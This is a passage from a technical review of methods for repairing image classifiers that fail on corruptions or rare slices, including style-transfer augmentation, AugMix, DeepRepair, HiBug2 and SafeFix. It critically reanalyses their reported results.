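The second and fourth columns do not rise together, as they should if shape were responsible for the robustness. Edge maps gave more shape answers than stylised photographs but lower robust accuracy than using no altered pictures. The blended pictures gave the highest robust accuracy with only 22 shape answers. The pattern was similar for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the compact MobileNetV2, although the blend did no better than stylised photographs on these. On 200 classes, adding edge maps before stylised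 photographs again increased shape answers but reduced robust accuracy from 52.4% to 47.7%.

The second stage of training complicates the comparison, because Mummadi and colleagues gave plain and stylised edge maps only a hundredth of the weight of ordinary photographs. A larger weight reduced clean accuracy. Those networks therefore finished with nearly clean-only training, which had also reduced robustness in the Stylized-ImageNet experiment. But their shape preference was measured after this stage, and they still preferred shape without being especially robust. The network trained first on edge maps and then on stylised photographs at full weight also preferred shape without being especially robust, and its training avoided this complication.

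Mummadi and colleagues conclude that style transfer works as strong augmentation that stays close to natural pictures, and that the preference for shape is a by-product. This seems the better reading of the evidence, though their experiments don't identify which features make a network robust. They also found that photographs worked nearly as well as paintings as a source of styles. When they used stylised pictures to adjust only the scale and shift settings in an ordinary network's normalisation layers, shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. This suggests that the network had already learned shape features but gave them little weight.

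Researchers still disagree about shape bias. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) pursues it to improve corruption robustness, while *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original premise in its title. The conflict pictures may also be a poor measure of shape preference. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that shape preference measured with these pictures increased more for a method aimed mainly at adversarial robustness than for methods designed to teach shape. A developer can measure accuracy on held-out failures without settling this dispute, but shouldn't take a high shape score as a sign that a repair worked.

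### Stylising real and generated pictures

Stylized-ImageNet gives each photograph one fixed style. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) instead apply AdaIN during training, using styles from 1,000 paintings, so a picture gets a new style nearly every time. They also apply it to a million pictures generated by a diffusion model. In each epoch, generated pictures replace some of the originals, so the total number stays the same.

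The third ingredient is TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen simple change to an image's geometry, colour or lighting and needs no second neural network. Siedel and colleagues tested every combination on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 categories) and TinyImageNet (slightly larger images in 200). All rows include random cropping and mirroring. Robust accuracy is averaged over all the corruption types in each benchmark, including the four extra ones.

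| Added augmentation | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet clean | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.43% | 48.84% | 61.95% | 24.61% |
| Style transfer | 78.94% | 62.27% | 64.21% | 34.82% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.85% | 65.87% | 67.99% | 39.40% |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 82.09% | 70.10% | 68.10% | 44.41% |
| Synthetic pictures | 80.26% | 51.96% | 73.37% | 33.74% |
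| Synthetic pictures and TrivialAugment | 82.27% | 67.10% | 73.72% | 45.57% |
| All three | 82.40% | 71.56% | 73.07% | 48.00% |

Style transfer alone raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by 13 points with no loss of clean accuracy, but the much simpler TrivialAugment raised it by 17. Part of that lead may come from TrivialAugment's lighting changes, which resemble some of the benchmark's brightness and contrast corruptions. Adding style transfer to TrivialAugment raised robust accuracy by more than four further points, so the two methods seem to improve robustness in partly different ways. A developer should probably try TrivialAugment first because it is simpler.

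Synthetic pictures added another 1.5 points on CIFAR-100-C and 3.6 on TinyImageNet-C. The 1.5-point gain is hard to judge because Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for each setting. They suggest that generated pictures have good shapes but unrealistic textures, and that style transfer replaces those textures. This relies on the shape explanation, which they did not test, and greater variety would explain the result just as well.

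Stylising synthetic pictures worsens their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of how closely the feature statistics of generated pictures match those of real ones. Lower values indicate a closer match. On CIFAR-100, FID rose from 3.32 with no stylised pictures to 13.06 with half of the synthetic pictures stylised. Yet robust accuracy was highest at about that share, in a test where 70% of the training pictures were synthetic. Developers who filter generated training data by FID alone could therefore discard useful pictures.

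The three-part method reached 74.9% on the 15 standard corruptions of CIFAR-100-C after 600 epochs of training with some added noise and random erasing. NoisyMix, the previous leader, reached 72.8% with the same number of epochs. But on a separate set of corruptions chosen to be unlike the standard ones, the three-part method scored 61.6% after normal training. TrivialAugment combined with Noisy Feature Mixup, which blends training examples and adds noise inside the network, scored 62.5%.

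### Tuning, bad combinations and cost

Developers have to choose how many original pictures to stylise, how many synthetic pictures to include, how many of those to stylise, and how strongly to stylise them all. Siedel and colleagues found that, on all three of their datasets (the third was CIFAR-10), robust accuracy generally peaked at a higher share of stylised pictures than clean accuracy did. They chose the shares with the highest average of the two accuracies. A lower share would be safer for a repair that must preserve clean accuracy.

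The best strength also differed between original and synthetic images. Original images did best at $\alpha = 1$. For synthetic images, high values increased robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, so Siedel and colleagues drew $\alpha$ at random between 0.1 and 1 for each one. They warn that their tuning probably overestimated the best share of synthetic images. The image generator was trained on the whole training set, including the part they held out for tuning, so its images resembled the tuning images more than they should have. An automatic search with 24 parallel trials didn't solve the problem. Its schedule gave about the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-100-C as manual tuning, but clean accuracy on TinyImageNet was nearly two percentage points lower.

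Some popular augmentations reduced accuracy when added to the three-part method. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and adjusts the label to match. Without style transfer, using both raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.4% to 82.2%. Adding them to that method lowered clean accuracy, and it lowered robust accuracy by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100-C and 2.7 on TinyImageNet-C. Siedel and colleagues don't establish why. Perhaps a stylised picture blended with another is too hard to classify, but that is a guess. Adding random erasing and noise improved robust accuracy by 2.2 points on CIFAR-100-C but reduced it by 0.8 on TinyImageNet-C, so even helpful additions need to be checked on each dataset.

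Style transfer with TrivialAugment made an epoch 2.7 times as long on CIFAR-100 (48 seconds instead of 18) and 2.6 times as long on TinyImageNet. Over the standard 300 epochs, CIFAR-100 training would take four hours instead of an hour and a half. This is practical for small images, and NoisyMix takes about as long. Siedel and colleagues didn't test the method on full-size ImageNet, however, so its training time and benefit there are unknown.

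They trained most of their networks from random weights, which counts as full retraining. The experiment closest to a repair used the patch-based network ViT-B/16, already trained on ImageNet. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, it reached a robust accuracy of 62.0% with the three-part method, 57.7% with TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise, and 54.6% with neither. Clean accuracy was about 88% in all three cases. This is encouraging, but TinyImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet pictures, so the network had probably been trained on sharper versions of many of them.

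### Which styles and where to apply them

Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the choice of styles in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*. They trained networks on street scenes from a video game to perform segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, and tested them on real street photographs. They scored the networks by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. A ResNet-18 scored 23.1 without style transfer and 32.5 with one random style per picture from a pool of 10,000 paintings. Expanding the pool from 15 paintings to 10,000 helped more than giving each picture three versions from the same 15. With the large pool, the complexity of the paintings' textures made no difference.

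Here too, a simple method, randomly changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, did about as well as style transfer with 15 paintings. In a larger network based on ResNet-50, these colour changes raised the score from 31.5 to 37.9, and the full recipe, which combines them with style transfer, reached 40.7.

In *Texture-Aware Strategies for Subregion Style Transfer Augmentation*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stylise only parts of each picture, since a strong style over the whole picture can damage the object. Their method chooses one patch at random and another where brightness changes most sharply between neighbouring pixels. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on only 5,000 labelled pictures of 96 by 96 pixels. It reached 81.7% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for patches chosen entirely at random and 76.1% for cropping and mirroring alone. They say the method improves robustness,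 but they measured accuracy only on unaltered test pictures, so their result is better evidence of reduced overfitting on a small dataset than of robustness.

Eisenhardt and colleagues also tried taking styles from the real street photographs in the test datasets, but paintings worked better. Styles from the target conditions are therefore not always the better choice. However, their goal was to do well on three varied datasets, so the result may not hold for a developer who wants to fix one known failure pattern.

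## Using the failed images themselves as styles

Yu and colleagues designed DeepRepair for developers who have some failed images but don't know what caused the failures. It redraws training images in the style of the failed ones. For example, if a failed image shows a frog in fog, DeepRepair should turn a clear training image of a dog into one of a dog in fog.

The redrawing uses a photorealistic method that Jaejun Yoo and colleagues published in 2019. Unlike AdaIN, it sends fine detail to the decoder separately, so the dog's outline and features should survive and its label should stay valid. But the frog's style also includes its green colour, so a dog redrawn with that single failure as the reference might come out green as well as foggy. With many references, the incidental colours vary from picture to picture while the shared fog recurs.

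### Choosing the reference images

Redrawing all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in the style of all 1,000 failures would produce 50 million pictures, so DeepRepair has to sample. Yu and colleagues tested the simplest method, picking failures at random, but prefer to sort the failures into five clusters first with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm starts with five provisional centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups settle. Within a cluster, images near the centre are supposed to be more likely to be chosen as styles.

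The printed formula for these probabilities barely has that effect. In a cluster of 200 images, the average size here, it gives near and distant images almost the same weight. The weights also don't add up to one, as probabilities must. Dividing them by their sum would fix this but leave them almost equal. If the code follows the formula, DeepRepair samples almost evenly within each cluster, and the main effect of clustering is probably that every cluster supplies some of the styles.

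### Blending with AugMix

DeepRepair doesn't train on the redrawn pictures directly. It blends them using the procedure that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in *AugMix* (2019). Applying many random changes in a row gives variety, but the picture soon stops looking like anything real. AugMix instead applies a few changes at a time, in three separate chains, and averages the results. DeepRepair adds style transfer to the available changes:

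1. Draw three operations. The first can be a style transfer from a sampled failure or one of nine simple operations, such as rotating, shifting or stretching the contrast. The other two are always simple.
2. Apply only the first operation, the first two or all three, chosen at random. The result is the output of one chain.
3. Repeat this until there are three outputs, and average them with random weights that add up to one.
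4. Blend the average with the original picture in a random proportion.

Style transfer is much slower than the simple operations, which is one reason for limiting it to the first step in a chain. Yu and colleagues also allow simple operations as the first step, to reduce the risk of overfitting to the collected failures.

For an original image $x$, chain outputs $c_1, c_2, c_3$, chain weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ and a blend $b$, the new image is

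$$x' = (1-b)\,x + b\,(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + w_3 c_3)$$

Take a pixel with a value of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose the three chains turn it into 150, 90 and 110, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is

$$0.5 \times 150 + 0.3 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 110 = 124$$

With a blend of 0.6, the final value is

$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 124 = 114.4$$

If only the first chain used a failure style, that chain makes up $0.5 \times 0.6$, or 30%, of the final picture. On average, a single chain makes up only one sixth, because its weight averages one third and the blend averages one half. So the network mostly trains on faint versions of the failure style, which helps keep the labels valid but limits how much the network can learn from any particular failure.

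### The consistency loss

AugMix makes two blended versions of each training picture and penalises the network for giving different answers to the three pictures. Let $p$ be the network's class probabilities for the original, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ those for the two blends. The loss is

$$J(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p;\,p_1;\,p_2)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three sets of probabilities are from their average $M = (p + p_1 + p_2)/3$:

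$$\text{JS}(p;\,p_1;\,p_2) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{KL}[p\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{KL}[p\,\|\,M] = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{M_i}$$

Suppose the only classes are dog and cat, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.8 for one blend and 0.4 for the other. The divergence is about 0.11. If the last probability rises to 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.009. The divergence is zero when all three predictions are identical, even if they are wrong.

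Only the first term of the loss uses the correct label, and it applies to the unaltered image. Every training step therefore rewards correct answers on ordinary images, which should help preserve clean accuracy.

AugMix is effective without any failure images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a network with fewer but wider layers than a standard ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and measured its error rate on CIFAR-10-C. The error rate was 26.9% with ordinary training, 17.0% with a single random chain per picture, 13.1% with several chains mixed together, and 11.2% with the consistency loss added. They excluded every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions, including changes in contrast and brightness. DeepRepair's extra work is justified only if it improves on AugMix's result.

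### Results on held-out failures

Yu and colleagues repaired AllConvNet, DenseNet and WideResNet separately for each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The original network got all the held-out failures wrong, so accuracy on them is the share that the repair fixed. The competing methods had access to the same 1,000 collected failures. The same photograph can appear in both the collected and held-out sets at different severities, so the results should be read with some caution.

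These are the shares of held-out failures fixed, averaged over the 15 corruptions:

| Repair method | AllConvNet | DenseNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout (blanks out a patch of each picture) | 13.5% | 18.3% | 19.5% |
| SENSEI | 14.3% | 14.8% | 11.0% |
| Few-Shot Guided Mix | 14.3% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| AugMix | 38.6% | 56.9% | 69.7% |
| DeepRepair without clustering | 53.8% | 61.9% | 66.7% |
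| DeepRepair | 55.2% | 63.7% | 69.8% |

Mixup and CutMix had lower averages than Cutout on all three networks. AugMix is DeepRepair's only serious competitor. DeepRepair leads it by nearly 17 points on AllConvNet, 7 on DenseNet and a tenth of a point on WideResNet.

The results for individual corruptions are more mixed than the averages:

| Corruption | AllConvNet: AugMix | AllConvNet: DeepRepair | DenseNet: AugMix | DenseNet: DeepRepair | WideResNet: AugMix | WideResNet: DeepRepair |
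|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 36.19% | 55.19% | 48.18% | 61.51% | 65.59% | 67.80% |
| Defocus blur | 47.91% | 68.98% | 64.63% | 71.97% | 79.36% | 74.99% |
| Fog | 29.86% | 49.08% | 48.37% | 57.81% | 62.09% | 67.09% |
| Brightness | 33.26% | 44.74% | 50.90% | 56.94% | 65.65% | 62.37% |
| Contrast | 29.88% | 34.90% | 58.36% | 67.00% | 69.70% | 64.54% |
| Pixelation | 44.56% | 55.69% | 65.08% | 60.32% | 63.44% | 67.73% |

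DeepRepair beats AugMix on all 15 corruptions with AllConvNet and on all but pixelation with DenseNet. With WideResNet, AugMix wins on nine: shot noise, impulse noise, defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, elastic transform and JPEG compression. Several of these margins are under a percentage point. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that AugMix is slightly better on several corruptions, but their examples include snow and pixelation, where DeepRepair is ahead in their table.

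They conclude that AugMix suits elaborately designed networks, while DeepRepair works consistently on all three. There may be a less interesting reason for the big gap on AllConvNet. Their AllConvNet mislabelled 30.7% of CIFAR-10-C before repair. Hendrycks and colleagues trained an AllConvNet from scratch with AugMix, without any failure images, and it mislabelled only 15.0%. To get from 30.7% to 15.0%, a network has to correct at least 51% of the failures, and more if it also makes new errors. In the DeepRepair comparison, AugMix fixed only 38.6% on average. So the AugMix baseline was probably poorly trained on this network, and DeepRepair's 55.2% is less impressive than it looks beside it. (This was full retraining, so it doesn't show that AugMix could have done as well as a repair.)

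Yu and colleagues report that clean accuracy rose on DenseNet and WideResNet and did not fall on the third network. AugMix alone might account for the rise. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained these two networks from scratch, AugMix reduced clean error from 5.8% to 4.9% on DenseNet and from 5.2% to 4.9% on WideResNet.

In the journal version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* in 2021, Yu and colleagues report an average improvement of 62.88% for the three networks, which matches the average of the earlier DeepRepair results. They also repaired two recurrent networks, which process their input as a sequence, and got a much lower average improvement of 39.02%.

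### What the clustering contributes

Clustering raised the share of fixed failures by an average of 2.1 percentage points compared with picking references at random. It helped in 33 of the 45 combinations of network and corruption and hurt in the other 12.

More than a third of the total gain comes from two combinations. Clustering raised the share of failures fixed from 43.93% to 61.51% for Gaussian noise on DenseNet, and from 50.80% to 69.44% for shot noise on WideResNet. The two lower scores look like unlucky runs of the version without clustering. On the same WideResNet, that version fixed 62.72% of Gaussian noise failures, and Gaussian noise looks much like shot noise. Without these two combinations, the average gain is about 1.4 points.

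The reversals are mostly small, but not all look random. For defocus blur, clustering made the result slightly worse on all three networks, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The largest loss was on pixelation with DenseNet, where the share of fixed failures fell from 65.87% to 60.32%. Yu and colleagues give one figure per combination and no margin of error, so it's hard to say how many of the smaller differences would recur in a second run.

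The experiment also doesn't test the reason for clustering well. Yu and colleagues introduced clustering because real failures are diverse and may have several causes, but every set of 1,000 failures in their tests comes from a single corruption. The clusters must therefore reflect something else, perhaps severity or background colour. A set that mixed fog, noise and blur would show whether clustering helps when a developer doesn't know how many patterns there are.

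### Do the failure images matter?

Yu and colleagues also tested each repaired AllConvNet on the other 14 corruptions. The networks improved about as much on these as on the corruption that had supplied the styles, and more than with any competing method. The researchers count this as a benefit, and it is one for anyone who mainly wants a more robust classifier.

It also casts doubt on the idea behind the method. If styles from foggy failures fix noise failures about as well as styles from noisy ones do, the noisy images contributed little specific to noise. DeepRepair may work mostly because it adds varied styles to AugMix, and styles from anywhere might have done as well.

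Experiments with arbitrary styles make this plausible. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding stylised pictures to AugMix lowered the mean corruption error from 68.4 to 64.9 but raised the clean error rate from 22.4% to 25.2%. Siedel and colleagues improved on TrivialAugment by adding styles from paintings. In street-scene experiments by Eisenhardt and colleagues, paintings worked better than styles from the target photographs.

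The WideResNet results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. DeepRepair did worse than AugMix on brightness and contrast, by three and five points, even though both should be easy for this kind of style transfer, which mainly copies colour and tone. On DenseNet, it did better than AugMix on both, by six and nine points. It's hard to find a rule in these results for which patterns the styles convey.

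Styles taken from failed images may still be more useful than random ones, because images that a classifier gets wrong may have something in common whatever the corruption, such as weak contrast between the object and its background. Testing this would require rerunning DeepRepair with paintings as its references, and then with images the classifier already labels correctly. Yu and colleagues report neither comparison. Until there is one, a developer with a modern network has good reason to try plain AugMix first, and to add failure styles only if they fix more held-out failures than paintings do.

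### Learning the augmentation from the failures

Failed images can also guide augmentation without serving as styles. *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses them to decide how strongly to apply each operation in an AugMix-like blend. Despite its name, the method doesn't blend failed images into training images.

For each failed image $x_j$ with true label $y_j$, the method applies every operation $O_i$ and searches for the weights that let the unrepaired classifier label the mixture correctly:

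$$\arg\min_{w}\ J\Big(f_\theta\Big(\sum_i w_i\,O_i(x_j)\Big),\,y_j\Big)$$

With 1,000 failures, this gives 1,000 lists of weights. The method then fits a Gaussian mixture model, a combination of several bell-shaped distributions, to these lists to capture which weights tend to be high together. During the repair, it draws new weights from this model, uses them to blend the training images, and applies the same kind of consistency loss as AugMix.

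It isn't obvious that this should work, because the search selects changes that make damaged images recognisable, and the repair applies those changes to undamaged ones. If the failed images are too dark, for example, the best weights might brighten them, and the repair would then add bright images to the training set when the classifier needs dark ones.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on a WideResNet with CIFAR-10. They made the failures by applying a random mixture of seven operations to the test images: contrast stretching, rotation, solarising (which inverts bright pixels) and the four combinations of these. They used 1,000 of the resulting failures for the repair and the rest for testing. The table gives the share of held-out failures fixed, averaged over ten runs.

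| Method | Fine-tuning on the failures only | Fine-tuning on failures and original training data |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 13.71% | 15.42% |
| AugMix | 22.30% | 26.30% |
| Few-Shot Guided Mix, fixed weights | 20.98% | 22.85% |
| Few-Shot Guided Mix, independent random weights | 22.05% | 26.93% |
| Few-Shot Guided Mix, full version | 26.89% | 27.17% |

The learned weights beat AugMix by 4.6 points when only the failures are available, but by less than one point when the original training data is also available. Most developers repairing their own classifier still have that data. The test also favoured the method, which augmented the training images with the same seven operations that had caused the failures. Ren and colleagues do not report clean accuracy.

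They then tested the repaired networks on failures from three other random mixtures of the operations. The full version, trained on all the data, fixed between 18.9% and 23.1% of these, compared with 27.17% for the mixture it had learned from. Unlike in DeepRepair, the network does seem to have learned something specific to the pattern of failures it was given, although the other mixtures may have been harder. There is no AugMix result on those mixtures to show whether they were.

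In the DeepRepair comparison, Few-Shot Guided Mix fixed only 11.9% of failures on WideResNet, while AugMix fixed 69.7%. This is strange because the two methods use the same loss and a similar blending step, and Ren and colleagues had found them nearly equal on the same type of network. Few-Shot Guided Mix's smaller set of operations might explain part of the gap. Learned weights can't add variety that the operations don't provide, and seven variations on three simple changes may not be enough for 15 different corruptions.

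Some of the same researchers later looked beyond the training images to the network's architecture. *ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repairs the architecture at the level of blocks, which are groups of layers.

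## Generating images of the conditions where the classifier fails

If a classifier fails on blond men, a text-to-image diffusion model can generate the missing pictures, which a corruption function or style transfer cannot do. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description, until a picture remains. In the repair formula, $T$ now returns pictures of the failing slice, either entirely new or edited from images in $D_{\text{train}}$.

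The developer therefore has to describe the failure in words first. If the description is wrong, the generator will produce training images for a problem the classifier doesn't have.

### Finding the slice with tags

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) tags every validation image and then searches for combinations of tags on which the classifier has low accuracy. The group's earlier tool, HiBug (2023), mainly used properties of the main object, such as its colour. HiBug2 also uses properties of the background and the whole image, such as clutter and sharpness.

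A version of GPT that accepts images proposes the attributes. It lists differences between pairs of images from the dataset and suggests attributes that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. HiBug2 then sets a fixed list of possible tags for each attribute and gives every image one tag per attribute.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. With $n$ attributes, $m$ tags for each and up to $k$ attributes per slice, there are

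$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\binom{n}{i}m^i$$

possible slices. For 72 attributes with four tags each, about 3.8 million slices combine exactly three attributes. HiBug2 can skip most of them because adding a tag never makes a slice larger. If fewer than ten images show white teddy bears, there is no need to look at white teddy bears on grass. For slices with four attributes, this makes the search about 510 times as fast as checking every combination.

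Chen and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of bear from ImageNet and counted the slices where accuracy was more than 20 points below average. ResNet-18 had 1,086 of them, including white teddy bears holding nothing, which it confused with polar bears. Many of these slices must overlap, and some are probably due to chance. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, a slice of ten images that is no harder than the rest will still fall that far below average about 5% of the time, so a search through thousands of small slices will find many that do.

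Chen and colleagues' repair experiment is more reassuring because it uses separate test images. They added 500 real images that matched the worst slices to the training data, and ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, averaged over five runs. Accuracy reached 83.2% with HiBug's slices and 81.7% with 500 randomly chosen images, so over 60% of the improvement came from having more images of any kind.

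### Finding a failure direction

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) starts from the classifier's errors rather than from a list of attributes. It uses CLIP, a network that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a caption that fits it get similar embeddings.

For each class, they take the embeddings of the validation images and fit a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates correctly labelled images from failure cases. It gives an embedding $z$ the score

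$$s(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

where a negative score predicts an error. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary, so moving an embedding in the direction $-w$ makes it look more like the failure cases.

Captions have embeddings in the same space, which makes it possible to describe this direction in words. Let $r$ be the embedding of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and $c$ that of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass". Jain and colleagues score the normalised difference

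$$\hat{c} = \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r \rVert}$$

Subtracting $r$ removes what the two captions share and leaves roughly "white" and "on the grass". The candidate with the most negative score becomes the description of the failure pattern.

To test this, they removed most of one subclass from each of the 20 broad classes in CIFAR-100, for example beavers from the aquatic mammals. The top caption named the depleted subclass in 80% of the classes, far better than chance, although there were only five captions to choose from each time.

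Chest X-rays were a more realistic test because nobody had planted a pattern in them. Among X-rays without an effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs), the method flagged images that were blurrier and darker than the rest. About 60% of the flagged images came from front-to-back exposures, compared with 38% of the whole class. The usual back-to-front exposure is clearer but requires the patient to stand, so the classifier may have used the type of exposure as a clue to whether the patient was ill.

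The method finds only one direction per class. If a class has two unrelated failure patterns, it may find only the more prominent one or a blend of the two.

### Checking the description on new images

A description can make sense and still miss the cause of the errors. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, checked this for Domino, a tool that automatically clusters images using their CLIP embeddings and the classifier's errors, then captions each cluster. They collected new photographs that matched each caption and counted how many the classifier got wrong.

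Depending on the version of Domino, between a third and about 60% of its captions were nonsensical or didn't mention the right object (for example, "a photo of setup by banana"). ViT-H/14, a very large patch-based network, failed on only 7 to 9% of photographs matching the remaining captions. One clear caption described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, but the network failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it. The failure rate was 28% for descriptions that people found using AdaVision, the researchers' own tool.

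The same check is useful before any repair. Testing the classifier on a few dozen new pictures that match the description will often show whether it has trouble with them, and this takes much less work than generating a thousand training images.

### Generating from a prompt alone

The simplest way to use a description is to give it to the generator unchanged. Jain and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, for a ResNet-18 classifier trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10. They generated 100 images per class from the captions for the failure directions and retrained only the classifier's last layer. Accuracy on the real test images closest to those captions improved more than it did with images generated from generic captions.

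They also generated pictures from captions describing images the network already found easy. Training on these pictures worked no better on easy test images than training on generic pictures. The benefit therefore seems to depend on targeting a weakness. However, they used CLIP both to select the captions and to determine which test images counted as hard, so any error in how CLIP interprets a caption would affect both the training and the test.

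The generator determines whatever the prompt doesn't specify, including pose, framing and background. It may also get the specified attributes wrong. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt for a sad, darker-skinned woman with red hair, for which standard diffusion models often produce a darker-skinned man with black hair. Such an image doesn't add an example to the slice where the classifier fails, and its label may be wrong.

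### Editing a real training image

SafeFix is designed to avoid both problems by starting from a real training image and checking the result. Its main experiment uses a classifier that detects whether people in CelebA portraits are wearing lipstick, with 80,000 training and 20,000 validation images.

A slice $S$ needs repair, by Xu and colleagues' definition, if it is both rare and inaccurate in the validation set $D_{\text{val}}$:

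$$|S \cap D_{\text{val}}| < \rho\,|D_{\text{val}}| \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Acc}(S) < \text{Acc}(D_{\text{val}}) - \epsilon$$

They set the rarity threshold $\rho$ to 5% and the accuracy margin $\epsilon$ to one percentage point. For ResNet-18, they chose red hair, brown skin and sad expressions. The repair then has four steps:

1. An edge detector reduces a training photograph to a soft line drawing.
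2. Stable Diffusion generates a new picture from a prompt such as "a person with vibrant red hair and brown skin", while ControlNet, an add-on network, keeps the picture close to the drawing.
3. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks each edited attribute and the original label. SafeFix keeps the picture only if every answer is yes.
4. The remaining pictures join the training set with their original labels, and the classifier trains again for 20 epochs.

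The line drawing preserves the face and pose but not the colours. This is a problem for a lipstick classifier, because the generator has to choose a new lip colour. The prompt includes an instruction to leave other colours unchanged, but the generator can't reliably follow it if the drawing is all it receives from the photograph. So the label check in step 3 is essential, even though Xu and colleagues report that over 98% of the generated pictures kept their label.

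About 70% of the CelebA edits passed every check. In one failed edit, the background turned reddish and the hair stayed the same. Sad expressions were the hardest to verify. Qwen2.5-VL, the main model used for the checks, accepted about 80% of them, while another model, LLaVA, accepted over 95%. Xu and colleagues sometimes call these figures accuracies, but a higher pass rate could just as well mean a more lenient filter.

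Generating 1,000 pictures took about an hour on one high-end graphics card, and filtering them took ten minutes. Xu and colleagues trained the CelebA classifiers from random weights, so the repair also includes the time for full retraining.

### SafeFix's results

The table gives accuracy on the CelebA validation set. The HiBug rows are for images generated from prompts alone. Mask-ControlNet generates varied faces from masks and doesn't target the slices where the classifier fails. "CLIP" in the table means an image classifier with CLIP's architecture.

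| Added pictures | Method | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90.68% | 85.07% | 89.85% |
| 1,000 | HiBug prompts | 90.93% | 87.60% | 90.03% |
| 1,000 | Mask-ControlNet | 90.81% | 87.45% | 90.01% |
| 1,000 | SafeFix | 91.69% | 87.65% | 90.72% |
| 10,000 | HiBug prompts | 90.76% | 86.01% | 89.96% |
| 10,000 | Mask-ControlNet | 90.91% | 87.88% | 90.07% |
| 10,000 | SafeFix | 91.71% | 87.08% | 90.52% |

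On ResNet-18, SafeFix gains about one point, clearly more than the other methods, and using ten times as many pictures adds almost nothing. On ViT-B/16, all three methods gain about the same with 1,000 pictures. With 10,000, the untargeted Mask-ControlNet is ahead, which contradicts Xu and colleagues' claim that SafeFix is consistently the most accurate.

They also tested the edge guidance and the filter separately, using ResNet-18 and 1,000 pictures:

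| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 90.93% | 91.15% |
| Edge-guided editing | 91.35% | 91.69% |

Editing real photographs seems to matter more than filtering. With 5,000 pictures, the filter added only 0.06 points to edge-guided editing and slightly lowered the result for prompts alone.

### Did SafeFix repair the slices it targeted?

Higher overall accuracy doesn't show that the targeted slices improved. The clearest case is red hair, for which Xu and colleagues give counts. After they added 10,000 generated pictures, the classifier correctly labelled 567 of the 621 red-haired validation images, up from 559, and about 200 more images across the whole validation set. Red hair therefore accounts for only eight of the roughly 200, although the other two slices may have contributed more.

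Red hair may not have been a failing slice. Xu and colleagues give its accuracy before the repair as 89.01% in one place and 90.02% in another. The overall accuracy was 90.68%, so only the lower figure is at least one point below it, as their definition of a failing slice requires. Even if the 621 images in the slice were of average difficulty, they would score that far below average about one time in five by chance.

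The numbers are smaller still on ImageNet10, a set of ten ImageNet classes such as backpacks and desks. SafeFix added 100 pictures aimed at pink objects and fabric textures. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 69.90% to 74.76% on pink objects and from 65.85% to 75.61% on fabric ones. Xu and colleagues don't give the slice sizes, but they can be partly inferred from the percentages. A flagged slice must contain fewer than 130 of the 2,600 validation images, and the only size below 130 that fits both pink figures is 103, so the improvement was five images. Before the repair, the pink slice was only two images short of average accuracy. The fabric figures fit a gain of four images in 41, eight in 82 or twelve in 123.

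Overall accuracy on ImageNet10 rose from 71.81% to 74.08%, a net gain of 59 correctly classified images. Even if the fabric slice was as large as possible, at least 42 of that net gain came from outside the two targeted slices. The extra images may have helped the classifier generally, or this training run may have gone better by chance. Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs, which would show how much the results vary.

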